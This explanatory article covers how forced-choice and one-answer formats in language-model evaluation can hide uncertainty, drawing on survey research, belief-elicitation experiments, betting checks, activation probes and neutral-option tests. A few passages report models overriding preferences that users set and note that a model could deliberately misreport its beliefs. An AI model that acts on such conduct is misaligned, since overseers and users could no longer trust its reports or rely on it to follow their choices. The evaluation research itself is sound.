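# Elicitation artefacts in language-model evaluation: how asking for one answer can hide a model's uncertainty

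## What a one-answer test records and what it can leave out

Developers, researchers and regulators evaluate language models largely by asking them fixed questions and counting the replies. Some questions have a correct answer, while others ask for a judgement or a preference. Assistants built on these models can answer in ordinary prose, but for both kinds of question the test often requires one answer, such as a letter, a word, or a yes or no. The evaluator then treats that answer as what the model knows, believes or prefers.

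A response format is the form an answer must take, such as one of several fixed options, free text, a number or a set of options. In a forced choice, the model must pick one listed option, and none of the options is neutral or "don't know". An elicitation artefact is a feature of the recorded answer that comes from how the evaluator asked rather than from what the model knows or prefers. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026), a study of 24 models, traces one such artefact to two-option prompts, which combine strength of preference, indifference and uncertainty into one outcome.

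Evaluators took the multiple-choice format from human exams. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, trace it to a 1914 Kansas reading test and attribute its later spread to automatic scoring. By their count, it made up 32% of the tasks in HELM, a widely used evaluation suite, and 71% of those in OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Real users seldom ask multiple-choice questions, and over 90% of their queries probably call for writing, code or explanation.

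### From a spread of probabilities to one letter

A language model builds a reply out of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software around the model selects one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. *AdaptThink* (2025), a paper on models that reason in writing before they answer, formally describes a reply as a sample from a conditional probability distribution, with a probability equal to the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. At any step, one token may have most of the probability, several may share most of it, or it may be spread almost evenly across many. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) treats these patterns as useful signals, but cautions that a dominant token helps only if the model's confidence is well founded.

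Sampling selects a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 30% comes up in about 30 runs out of 100. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token. A setting known as temperature moves between these two behaviours. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature T before it turns them into probabilities. For two options that have probabilities p and 1 − p at T = 1, the result is:

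P(A) = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Low temperatures stretch a small lead into a large one, and "temperature zero" is the conventional name for greedy decoding. Here is how often three models would answer A if they differed only in how strongly they leaned that way:

| Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 60% | 100% |
| 55% | 60% | 88% | 100% |
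| 99% | 99.99% | over 99.99% | 100% |

An evaluation that keeps only the most likely option records A both for a model that gives A a 51% probability and for one that gives it 99%, so the two models look the same in the results file.

The loss adds up over a whole test. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 55% and option B 45% on each of 100 questions. Greedy decoding would record A every time, and a reader would think the model was certain of A throughout. Sampling one reply per question would record about 55 As and 45 Bs. These totals are closer to the model's probabilities, but they don't show how uncertain it was on any single question, because a model that was certain of A on 55 questions and certain of B on the other 45 would produce the same totals.

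Evaluators differ in the temperature they use and the number of answers they sample. *MuSeToM* (2026), a benchmark of how models revise beliefs in stories, compared prompt wordings using one reply per model, item and condition at temperature zero, and acknowledges that this limits how far its comparison applies to repeated runs. Other researchers leave the temperature at 1 and sample once or many times. These choices can affect a study's conclusions. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) examined prompting and decoding methods on the World Values Survey in three languages. It warns that, depending on the setup, a study can overestimate or underestimate how closely a model's values resemble those of a human population.

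An evaluator with access to token probabilities could skip the selection step and read the probability the model assigns to each option label as the first token of its reply. In the example above, these first-token probabilities would show the 51/49 split directly. However, *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, avoids them because earlier work found them brittle, and instead has the model name its choice in a structured reply. This makes the choice easier to read but still records only one option.

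The other difficulty arises when models reason before answering. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) reports that, in models that take both images and text, written reasoning tends to make the answer token's probability a less reliable sign of doubt. By the time the model reaches its answer, the reasoning has already committed it to one, so the probability mostly measures agreement with that reasoning. In one example the correct length is 2 inches, but the model reasons towards 3, and its confidence in 3 rises sharply as it does so. A model could in principle put 99% on A in half its runs and 99% on B in the other half. Agreement across ten sampled answers stayed much more reliable as a guide to which answers were right.

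### Five things behind the same letter

Leaving aside whether a language model holds beliefs in any full sense, a recorded "A" can hide any of at least five situations. They need different tests, and a test designed for one can give a misleading result for another.

The most familiar kind of uncertainty is about facts. A model asked which of two treaties came first, for example, may have only weak grounds for its answer. Since a correct answer exists, an evaluator can check whether the model is wrong more often on questions where it shows signs of doubt. Welch and colleagues judged their measures this way, by how well each ranked correct answers above incorrect ones.

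An evaluator has no answer key for indifference between options, but can test for it by swapping their order, or making one slightly better, and seeing whether the choice changes. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), a formal study of learning values from either-or choices, distinguishes people who are indifferent from people who are conflicted. Making one option slightly better can help tell them apart, because it should decide the choice for someone who is indifferent but may not sway someone with weighty reasons on both sides.

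A question can also leave out a fact that the answer depends on. Whether an employee should report a colleague's error may depend on whether the error endangered anyone, and a model might have a firm view on each version of the case while the question specifies neither. An evaluator can test for this by supplying the missing fact both ways and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. A low confidence level alone would not distinguish this case from plain doubt. Mahajan and colleagues offered "Depends" and "Equal Preference" as separate replies, so that a model could express either uncertainty about the context or indifference. Answers to such questions also seem to depend on format. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared free-form and multiple-choice versions of queries in which the preference is undetermined, and found a significant difference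 in roughly half the comparisons, from 8 of 20 for one model to 11 of 20 for another.

Some questions have several acceptable answers. Balepur and colleagues reproduce a commonsense item about Ash, who retakes a failed test and does well. The options for how Ash feels are "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud". The answer key marks "accomplished" as correct, but people who rated the options found "proud" the most plausible. In the ratings Balepur and colleagues cite, people judged a supposedly wrong option the most plausible more than 20% of the time. A model could be quite sure that all three words fit, in which case there is no doubt to measure. The useful question is which options are reasonable, and those options form the response set.

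An evaluator can see how a model's answers vary between runs only by repeating the question, which gives an answer distribution, the share of runs in which the model gives each answer. This distribution can still mislead if the model favours a label. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, put 18 value dilemmas to nine models 40 times each, swapping the labels A and B halfway through. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in 20 out of 20 runs under both labellings. The model was repeating a letter, but without the swap it would have appeared to have a firm preference between the options, and averaging the results across the swap gave a score of exactly 0.50, which looks like perfect balance. Through a subscription client that asked for only a letter, it favoured the same letter under both labellings on 61% of the dilemmas. With reasoning enabled, the share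 fell to 22%.

### The argument over "no opinion" in human surveys

Survey researchers met this problem long before anyone tested a language model. Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same policy questions at intervals of about two years. Only about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Converse proposed that some people had stable opinions and the rest answered as though tossing a coin. If that model held exactly, 13 in 20 would imply that about 30% had an opinion and 70% did not. The model fit almost perfectly for one abstract question, on government versus private enterprise in areas such as housing, and less well for the others.

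Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, interpreted similar instability differently. Only 45% to 55% of respondents in their data gave the same answer after six months. They argued that most people are ambivalent rather than without opinions: they hold conflicting considerations and answer from whichever come to mind at the time. A "no opinion" option may therefore lose much of what an ambivalent person could have told the interviewer, though it suits someone with nothing to report.

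Jon Krosnick's 1991 theory of satisficing instead explains "don't know" answers by effort. It holds that respondents who find a question laborious settle for a good-enough answer, and that "don't know" is one of the easiest to give. Krosnick and others later found that offering the option shrank the usable sample without improving the answers, and many survey organisations stopped offering it. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024) tested the option again in an experiment on 4,810 Americans. Non-answers made up 15% of responses when "don't know" was listed and 0.05% when it was not, even though respondents were free to skip. On the federal estate tax, 38.5% chose "don't know" when it was offered. Offering the option changed the overall balance of opinion by about one percentage point on average, a non-significant change that favours Krosnick's side. But among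 the least informed respondents, the shifts were large on some issues. Their support for keeping the estate tax was close to half without the option and 39% with it.

These survey findings can suggest hypotheses about models, but they are a poor basis for predictions. A survey collects one answer from each of many people, so undecided respondents who guess at random pull the total towards 50–50. Greedy decoding takes the most likely answer from one model, so a model that is just as undecided can give the same answer every time. People may also give an easy answer because they are tired or want to be polite to an interviewer, and there is no good reason to assume that a model's answering habits have the same causes.

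Direct comparisons support this caution. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, applied five classic changes of survey wording to nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, with 50 samples per question. No model matched the human pattern on all five, and typing errors that don't affect people's answers changed every model's. Unlike people, the models did not shift more with wording when they were unsure. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five newer models for the human tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts. In English they leaned towards "no" instead, and four of the five did so even when the question was "do you disagree?", so that "no" meant agreement. The lean towards "no" may be temporary, as *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds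 some current models strongly inclined to "yes" and others to "no".

### Two opposed worries

A forced answer may suggest a position that the model doesn't hold. A model with no lean, or a lean of one percentage point, must still produce a letter, and the habits just described may decide which. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, cites evidence that correcting for the order and labelling of options moves models' answers towards a uniform spread. That evidence suggests that much of what looked like opinion was a response to the layout of the question.

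An unforced answer may also hide a position. Elkjær and Wlezien cite research by Adam Berinsky, who found that a "don't know" option in surveys let people avoid giving socially unacceptable answers on racial integration. Developers commonly train assistants to be even-handed on contested subjects, so a balanced answer might reflect that training and reveal little about what the model would do when it has to act. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes a spot check in which five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 were balanced. The model may have had no preference, or free text may have let it avoid showing one. The wider literature that *GYROval* reviews is also mixed. One study found that measured cultural leanings grow stronger without fixed options, while another found multiple-choice and open answers fairly consistent.

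How much either worry matters depends partly on how the evaluator uses the result. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* modelled a learner who infers someone's values from forced choices without knowing that the person was sometimes torn or indifferent. When the person resolved indecision in a way the learner did not assume, the errors in the inferred values reached 14% to 24% of the worst case. One such way was an even coin toss, though it did not push the inferred values in any particular direction. But if the learner only wanted to make good choices on the person's behalf, those choices were only slightly worse on average. By analogy, a forced answer may be good enough for predicting which of two actions a deployed model will take, but still describe its values poorly.

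## Deciding whether the model holds an uncertainty that can be measured

Both worries assume that the model has a position, or some degree of doubt, apart from the answer it prints. If it has neither, a balanced answer in one format and a firm answer in another are just two outputs, and the firm answer conceals no doubt. A model's uncertainty about a question is held if it shows in the model's other responses or internal states, whether or not its single answer expresses it. An evaluator who claims that a test concealed held uncertainty therefore needs evidence from outside the test. Researchers disagree about what that evidence should be, partly because they disagree about what a belief is.

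### What it would mean for a model to believe something

One view, which philosophers call interpretationism, is that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if an observer can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) takes this definition from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) gives the example of someone buying a cup of coffee. A desire for coffee and a belief that buying a cup is the best way to get it explain the purchase simply. An explanation in terms of the buyer's cells would be far more complex, without enough extra accuracy to justify the complexity. An evaluator applying this view would ask whether ascribing a 60% belief to a model helps to predict what it does under other prompts.

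Other philosophers look for a state inside the system. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants, for the sake of argument, that language models have internal states that represent the world, but points out that not every such state is a belief. Beliefs are judged by whether they are true, so a false belief is defective in a way that a picture of an imaginary house is not. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, require both internal representations and dispositions to act. On this view, predicting a model's behaviour well would not be enough, and an evaluator would also want to know what happens inside the network.

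A sceptic can reply that each prompt produces its own answer. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) take seriously the possibility that a probability a model writes down may be just more text, unconnected to anything else it writes or decides. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) takes a milder position, treating a model as a mixture of views, each with some probability, rather than as having a single coherent view. If so, a model that picks A in 60% of runs need not be 60% confident of A in any of them.

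Some researchers avoid the dispute by adopting a practical definition of belief. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring how far models give in to their users, uses "belief" only for the probability estimates that a prompt elicits and assumes nothing about internal states. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) also takes a practical approach, and remarks that many strict definitions would exclude beliefs that people really hold. These definitions don't establish that the probability a model gives under one prompt is related to its answer under another. Researchers can test this by checking how well a model's responses to some prompts predict its responses to others. If each prompt created its own answer, the responses to some would help little in predicting the rest.

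### Predicting sixteen responses from one number

Smolin and Wilder ran this experiment on nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They collected 500 cases in each of three domains, and each case had an unknown with a yes-or-no answer. In the medical domain, the unknown was whether a patient from a US health survey had chronic kidney disease. The second domain used transcripts of Werewolf, a game with hidden roles, and the unknown was whether a given player was a werewolf. In the third, the models read descriptions of two conditions from a social-science experiment and judged whether the first had produced the higher average outcome.

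For every case, each model answered 16 prompts at temperature 1, reasoning in writing before each answer. The kidney-disease prompts were as follows:

| Type of prompt | Number | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | State the probability of disease, from 0 to 1 |
| Graded judgement | 2 | Choose one of five likelihood labels, or one of five probability ranges |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
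| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 33.3%, 20%, 10% or 5% |
| Bet | 4 | Accept or decline a gain of 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if the disease is present, against a loss of 1 if it is not |
| Decision with stated costs | 4 | Screen or not, when missing a case costs 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as much as a needless screening |

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief that the answer to the unknown is yes. For each two-option prompt, they assumed this relationship:

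logit Pr(action) = a + b·logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)) and b > 0

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The numbers a and b depend on the prompt and stay the same for every case, while z varies from case to case. The model is equally likely to act or not at the degree of belief z where logit(z) = −a/b. A larger b makes behaviour change more sharply around that point, and a very large b would amount to a strict cut-off. Suppose a model is evenly split at z = 1/3. At z = 0.6, it would take the action 75% of the time if b were 1, and 96% of the time if b were 3.

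The restriction to steadily rising curves matters because a flexible enough formula could encode any pattern of behaviour in a single number. To put z on a meaningful scale, Smolin and Wilder treated the model's stated probability (the number it writes when asked how likely something is) as a noisy reading of z that is right on average.

They used one set of cases to estimate a and b for every prompt. On a separate set, they inferred z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict responses they had withheld. They predicted the 13 decisions from the three probability judgements, and then the three judgements from the 13 decisions. They scored the predictions mainly by how often they put two cases in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5.

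The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their responses. Weaker models scored much lower. In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder predicted a kind of decision, or a whole domain, that they had not used to fit the formula. Predictions stayed highly accurate for the strongest models but got worse for weaker ones. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one, or more flexible curves, made almost no difference.

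These results count against the idea that a strong model's answers are unconnected, but they are less decisive against a more careful sceptic. If the model worked out its answer afresh for each of the sixteen prompts, the answers would still agree to some extent because the patient record was the same. An observer could therefore predict one response from another even if the model stored no degree of belief in between. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. The predictive result may be enough for someone who only needs to know whether a test answer fairly summarises a model's behaviour.

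In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder kept the record fixed and varied the reasoning. For 30 cases in each domain, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five separate pieces of reasoning about the unknown, without asking them to settle on a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece. The preceding piece of reasoning accounted for about half the variance in a model's stated probabilities for the same case. Responses that followed the same piece also generally predicted each other better than those that followed different pieces, sometimes by a wide margin.

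The degree of belief therefore seems to belong partly to the trained model and partly to the particular run. This gives the mixture view some support, although evidence from a different run still predicted responses better than guessing. It also means that if someone asks for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, the two answers may disagree only because the model's reasoning differed between the conversations.

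The most useful finding for evaluators may be that, in the best models, the stated probability alone recovered over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder obtained from all the other responses together. An evaluator who doubts a forced yes or no from such a model can therefore learn a good deal by also asking how likely the yes is. If there are more than two possible answers, the evaluator can ask for the probability of each. The stated probability was a much poorer guide in weak models, so evaluators should check it before relying on it.

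### Checking a stated probability with a bet

The bets in Smolin and Wilder's experiment provide one such check, and it needs no statistical fitting. Suppose a bet gains r points if an event happens and loses one point if it doesn't. For someone who gives the event probability p, the expected gain is:

p·r − (1 − p)

The expected gain from accepting is positive when p is above a threshold of 1/(r + 1). At r = 2 the threshold is 33.3%. A model that has stated 60% should accept, because its expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.8 points. If it declines, either the 60% or the decision needs explaining.

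One accepted bet is weak evidence, since a model that accepts every bet would also pass. Varying r makes the check stricter. The table gives the expected gain in points for a model that has stated 60% and one that has stated 15%.

| Gain if the event happens (r) | Threshold | Expected gain at 60% | Expected gain at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | +0.80 | −0.55 |
| 4 | 20% | +2.00 | −0.25 |
| 9 | 10% | +5.00 | +0.50 |
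| 19 | 5% | +11.00 | +2.00 |

The model at 15% should decline the first two bets and accept the last two. The model at 60% should accept all four, and so should a model at 95%, so these bets don't distinguish between those two models. An evaluator would have to set r below 1 to distinguish them. For example, risking nine points to gain one (r = 1/9) puts the threshold at 90%. An ordinary forced choice between "yes" and "no" resembles a bet at r = 1, with a threshold of 50%.

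Another test is to word the same decision in different ways. If a missed case is r times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is again 1/(r + 1), and a prompt can also state the threshold directly. A model that weighed only probabilities and points would start acting at the same degree of belief under all three wordings. Smolin and Wilder estimated the thresholds that models actually used. Of the three models whose thresholds they plot, GPT-5.6 Terra came closer to the instructed thresholds than Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B. The wording clearly affected weaker models, which often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the prompt described the action as a bet. It had little effect on the strongest models.

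A model may decline a bet even when its stated probability is meaningful. The threshold of 1/(r + 1) assumes indifference to risk, and someone who dislikes losing points might reasonably want better odds. A model may also disregard the payoffs in the prompt. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a second study by Yamin and colleagues, which found that models tend to revert to their own preferences when a user specifies different ones. Patterns over many cases help to separate these explanations. If a model consistently switches at 50% where the payoffs imply 33.3%, its decisions still follow its stated probabilities, but with a different cut-off. If it accepts and declines bets with no relation to its stated probabilities, the evaluator can learn little about its choices from them.

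### Where stated confidence and action come apart

Several studies have found worse mismatches than Smolin and Wilder did. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small. They asked the models how likely various future events were, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and then had them bet at the market's odds. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely should bet on it if the market's odds imply 50%, and against it if they imply 70%. Most of the models bet correctly in a warm-up with a fair coin.

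On real questions the models did far worse. No model chose the side implied by its own confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models chose the wrong side more often than not. Yet the bets were consistent with one another when Pal and colleagues changed the goal from maximising money to maximising its logarithm. The direction of the bets in the two versions correlated at around 90%. Something stable seems to have guided the bets, but it was not the confidence elicited by the earlier question.

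Two further tests gave milder results. Models that could look up answers to trivia questions tended to search more often when their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and close to zero for some combinations of model and method. When a user told the models that their answer was wrong, they were somewhat more likely to defend high-confidence answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did best on this test, while the two Gemini models did no better than the small open ones.

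Smolin and Wilder's strongest models are considerably newer than Pal and colleagues', which probably explains part of the disagreement between the two studies. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since Pal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. The studies also set different standards. Smolin and Wilder's main analysis let each prompt have its own threshold, so a model that bet only at unusually good odds would still count as predictable. Pal and colleagues' betting test compares each bet with the best one given the elicited confidence. Flaws in Pal and colleagues' confidence measures may also contribute to the disagreement. One measure uses the probability of "T" or "F" when the model is allowed no other reply, which is itself a forced choice.

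Pal and colleagues consider both explanations plausible. The methods for eliciting confidence may not measure what the model acts on, or the model may have no fixed internal confidence to measure. They also found that well-calibrated models did not always act consistently. A model is well calibrated if the things it calls 70% likely turn out true about 70% of the time. Across their tests, the correlation between calibration and consistency averaged only 0.17, so a good calibration score doesn't show that a model's stated probabilities guide its behaviour.

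Yamin and colleagues designed a test that needs no assumption about a model's attitude to risk. They gave descriptions of patients to DeepSeek R1, Llama-4 Scout and GPT-5, which they ran with both minimal and high reasoning. In one conversation the model stated the probability of a condition, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred. If the stated probability contained all the information the model had used, knowing the decision as well would not help predict whether the patient had the condition. The decision improved the prediction in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, though only slightly for most models. On average, it cut prediction error by about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 15% for Llama-4 Scout.

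This result is compatible with a model that has a single degree of belief and reports it imperfectly. The decision would then be a second reading of that belief, and the two readings together would be more informative than the stated probability alone. Smolin and Wilder (Wilder also worked on the earlier study) checked this by repeating the test with z, inferred from all 16 responses, in place of the stated probability. For highly capable models, the leftover information fell below 5% on their measure. Yamin and colleagues stress that even passing the test perfectly would show only that a model behaves like a rational agent with the reported belief, and would not rule out a model sophisticated enough to misreport its belief deliberately.

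Stated probabilities can also contradict each other. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) explains the classic test for this, known as a Dutch book. Suppose an agent assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. It should then be willing to pay 1.1 for two tickets, one on each outcome, that each pay 1 if their outcome happens. Only one ticket will pay, so the agent loses 0.1 either way. The paper applies the test both within one conversation and across separate ones. Coherence across conversations is a much stronger requirement, because within a single conversation the model can see its earlier numbers and adjust the later ones to fit.

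Coherence also covers how probabilities should change with new evidence, which Bayes' rule specifies. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. They found that some gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often did better on the eventual task than exact calculation, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world were wrong to begin with. Filbry and colleagues found that models generally broke Bayes' rule but improved drastically when they could reason at length and run code.

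Incoherence of this kind is a problem for anyone who wants to calculate with a model's probabilities. It is weaker evidence that the model has no beliefs, since people's probabilities are incoherent too. Yamin and colleagues also found that the models whose decisions best matched their stated probabilities did not necessarily have coherent probabilities.

A model's decision to answer can also fail to match its stated confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models to avoid penalties for wrong answers. Their stated confidence was often informative, but they mostly kept answering even when the penalties made it better to abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". Withholding answers whenever stated confidence was low would have avoided large losses. So when a model answers despite having the option to abstain, an evaluator should not conclude that it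 had no doubt. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that ordinary question-answering tests can't detect this problem because they include no separate action to compare with the stated belief.

### Answers and doubts in the activations

Anyone with access to a model's weights can also examine its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers often do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from the activations, such as whether an answer is correct. If a probe can pick out correct answers that the model does not give, the model may contain information that its answers don't show.

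Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested this with about 1,700 factual questions and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it had not come up. They defined a model's knowledge of the answer as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scored higher. This let them compare two scores from outside the model with one from inside it. The outside scores were the probability of generating an answer and the probability that the model would call the answer true when asked. The inside score came from a probe trained on other questions.

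Their example is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Ranking the answers by Gemma's probability of generating them put three of the eight pairs in the correct order. Asking Gemma whether each answer was true put five in the correct order, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

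Across all the questions, the probe detected 40% more knowledge on average than the best outside score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model had given that answer a probability below 1% and had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 tries. For facts like these, asking the question repeatedly would not reveal what the activations contain.

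*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a similar gap for degrees of belief in games where players have incomplete information. In early rounds, beliefs read from the models' internal states followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the beliefs the models stated. This advantage may not help much in long games, because belief updating deteriorated over extended interactions.

The main objection is that a probe may find information the model does not use. Yamin and colleagues note that a probe needs labelled examples, which bring in outside knowledge and make it harder to interpret the result as the model's own belief. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against the simplest form of this problem by keeping the test facts out of the probe's training data. But a probe could still learn to combine information in the activations in a way the model never does. For instance, the activations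 for the Volvo question might contain an association between "B58" and buses that the model does not use to choose its answer.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) show that a probe can detect an error in a model's working without predicting whether the model will answer wrongly. They gave models of 3 to 8 billion parameters multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one. A probe distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones almost perfectly, scoring above 0.98, where guessing scores 0.5. But the same probe was close to guessing when used to predict which corrupted problems would end in a wrong answer. When asked for a confidence score, the models gave only two values, and they were wrong about equally often at both.

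That result does not prove that the models ignored the corruption. A signal that is equally strong in every corrupted problem can't separate the ones that end well from the ones that end badly, even if the model makes some use of it. A more direct test is to change the internal state and see whether the answer changes. Gekhman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers steered a model this way to answer correctly where it had failed before. This is better evidence of use than a probe's accuracy alone, though the researcher still has to show that the change acted on existing knowledge rather than pushing the model towards the right answer.

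When a probe chooses among a model's outputs, the choice takes place outside the model. Gekhman and colleagues raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7% by using a probe to pick from 1,000 sampled answers. The gain shows that the activations contain useful information, but not whether the model would ever use it unaided. An evaluator who finds doubt only with a probe, and not in stated probabilities, bets or repeated answers, should be cautious about saying that a forced answer hid the model's uncertainty.

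## Adding neutral, conditional and uncertain options

An evaluator can also look for a model's uncertainty without examining its activations. They can ask a forced-choice question, then ask it again with an extra option such as "no preference" or "it depends". If the model chooses the extra option, its forced answer may have overstated its position. But the model might also choose that option to avoid a sensitive subject, so the evaluator has to find out why it did.

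### Running the comparison

The two versions should share the same question, instructions, temperature and number of runs, so that only the extra option differs. The evaluator then calculates the neutrality rate, the share of questions on which the model picks a neutral or "it depends" option when it has one, and looks at how the other answers divide. Suppose a model answers 100 forced choices with 60 As and 40 Bs. Here are three results it could give with a neutral option:

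| | A | B | Neutral | A's share of the A and B answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 60 | 40 | – | 60% |
| Half of each side turns neutral | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60% |
| Mostly As turn neutral | 15 | 35 | 50 | 30% |
| Mostly Bs turn neutral | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |

The neutrality rate is 50% in all three cases. If half of the As and half of the Bs become neutral, the forced choices exaggerated how firm the model was but showed its overall lean correctly. If mostly As become neutral, the model leans towards B on the questions where it still chooses A or B, so the forced total showed a lean in the wrong direction. If mostly Bs become neutral, the forced total understated the lean towards A.

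Totals can hide changes on individual questions, so it helps to compare each question's answer in the forced version with its answer in the version that adds options. Running the forced version twice shows how much change to expect from random sampling alone.

An extra option also adds a label and lengthens the list. A model that tends to pick the last option will look neutral if the neutral option always comes last, so the evaluator should vary its position. Mahajan and colleagues swapped the order of the values they asked about but always listed the neutral replies as C and D, so some of the neutrality they measured could come from a tendency to choose those letters.

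### Four options that are not interchangeable

"Equal", "it depends", "don't know" and "prefer not to answer" all let a model avoid taking a side, but a sincere respondent would use them for different reasons. If the question is whether privacy or truthfulness should have priority, "equal" means that the two matter to the same degree. "It depends" suits someone who would favour privacy in some cases and truthfulness in others, and who may have no doubts about any particular case. "Don't know" implies that there is an answer the respondent lacks, and on factual questions it counts as abstention. "Prefer not to answer" doesn't reveal the respondent's view, which may be strong.

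An evaluator can't treat every neutral answer as uncertainty. Mahajan and colleagues' "it depends" option also covered "cannot decide", so a model with a clear rule for every circumstance would choose the same reply as a model with no view. In *MuSeToM*, the extra option means that the story doesn't give enough information to determine whether a character changed their belief. A model could make that judgement about the story with complete confidence.

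### Whether GPT-4o valued lives differently by country

A dispute over GPT-4o shows how much omitting a neutral option can affect results. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have coherent preferences. They gave each of 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They also forced models to choose between saving some number of people from one country and some number from another. They concluded that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

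Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced format was responsible. They asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving one person from one country and saving one person from another, using the same 11 countries as Mazeika and colleagues. One scale had five points, with "No preference" in the middle, and the other had the same labels without the midpoint. They ran every pair three times in each order, for 330 ratings per scale.

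GPT-4o chose "No preference" every time on the five-point scale but ranked some countries above others on the four-point scale. Khan and colleagues concluded that models largely construct such answers in response to how the evaluator asks, and that reading the answers as built-in bias risks attributing an effect of the test to the model.

Mazeika and colleagues' method has better defences against this objection than a single forced answer would. They asked about each pair in both orders, sampled repeatedly and pooled the results. They then assumed that the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with a standard deviation σ, which gives the probability of choosing x over y:

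P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the two averages are equal, the probability is 50%, so the method can represent indifference as an even split, although no single reply can express it. With both standard deviations at 1, a difference of 0.25 between the averages gives 57%, and a difference of 1 gives 76%. If GPT-4o had only favoured the letter A, swapping the order would also have produced an even split, and the results would not have ranked the countries.

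Mazeika and colleagues also checked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If each choice were a coin toss, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did, so their choices across the 500 outcomes were far from arbitrary.

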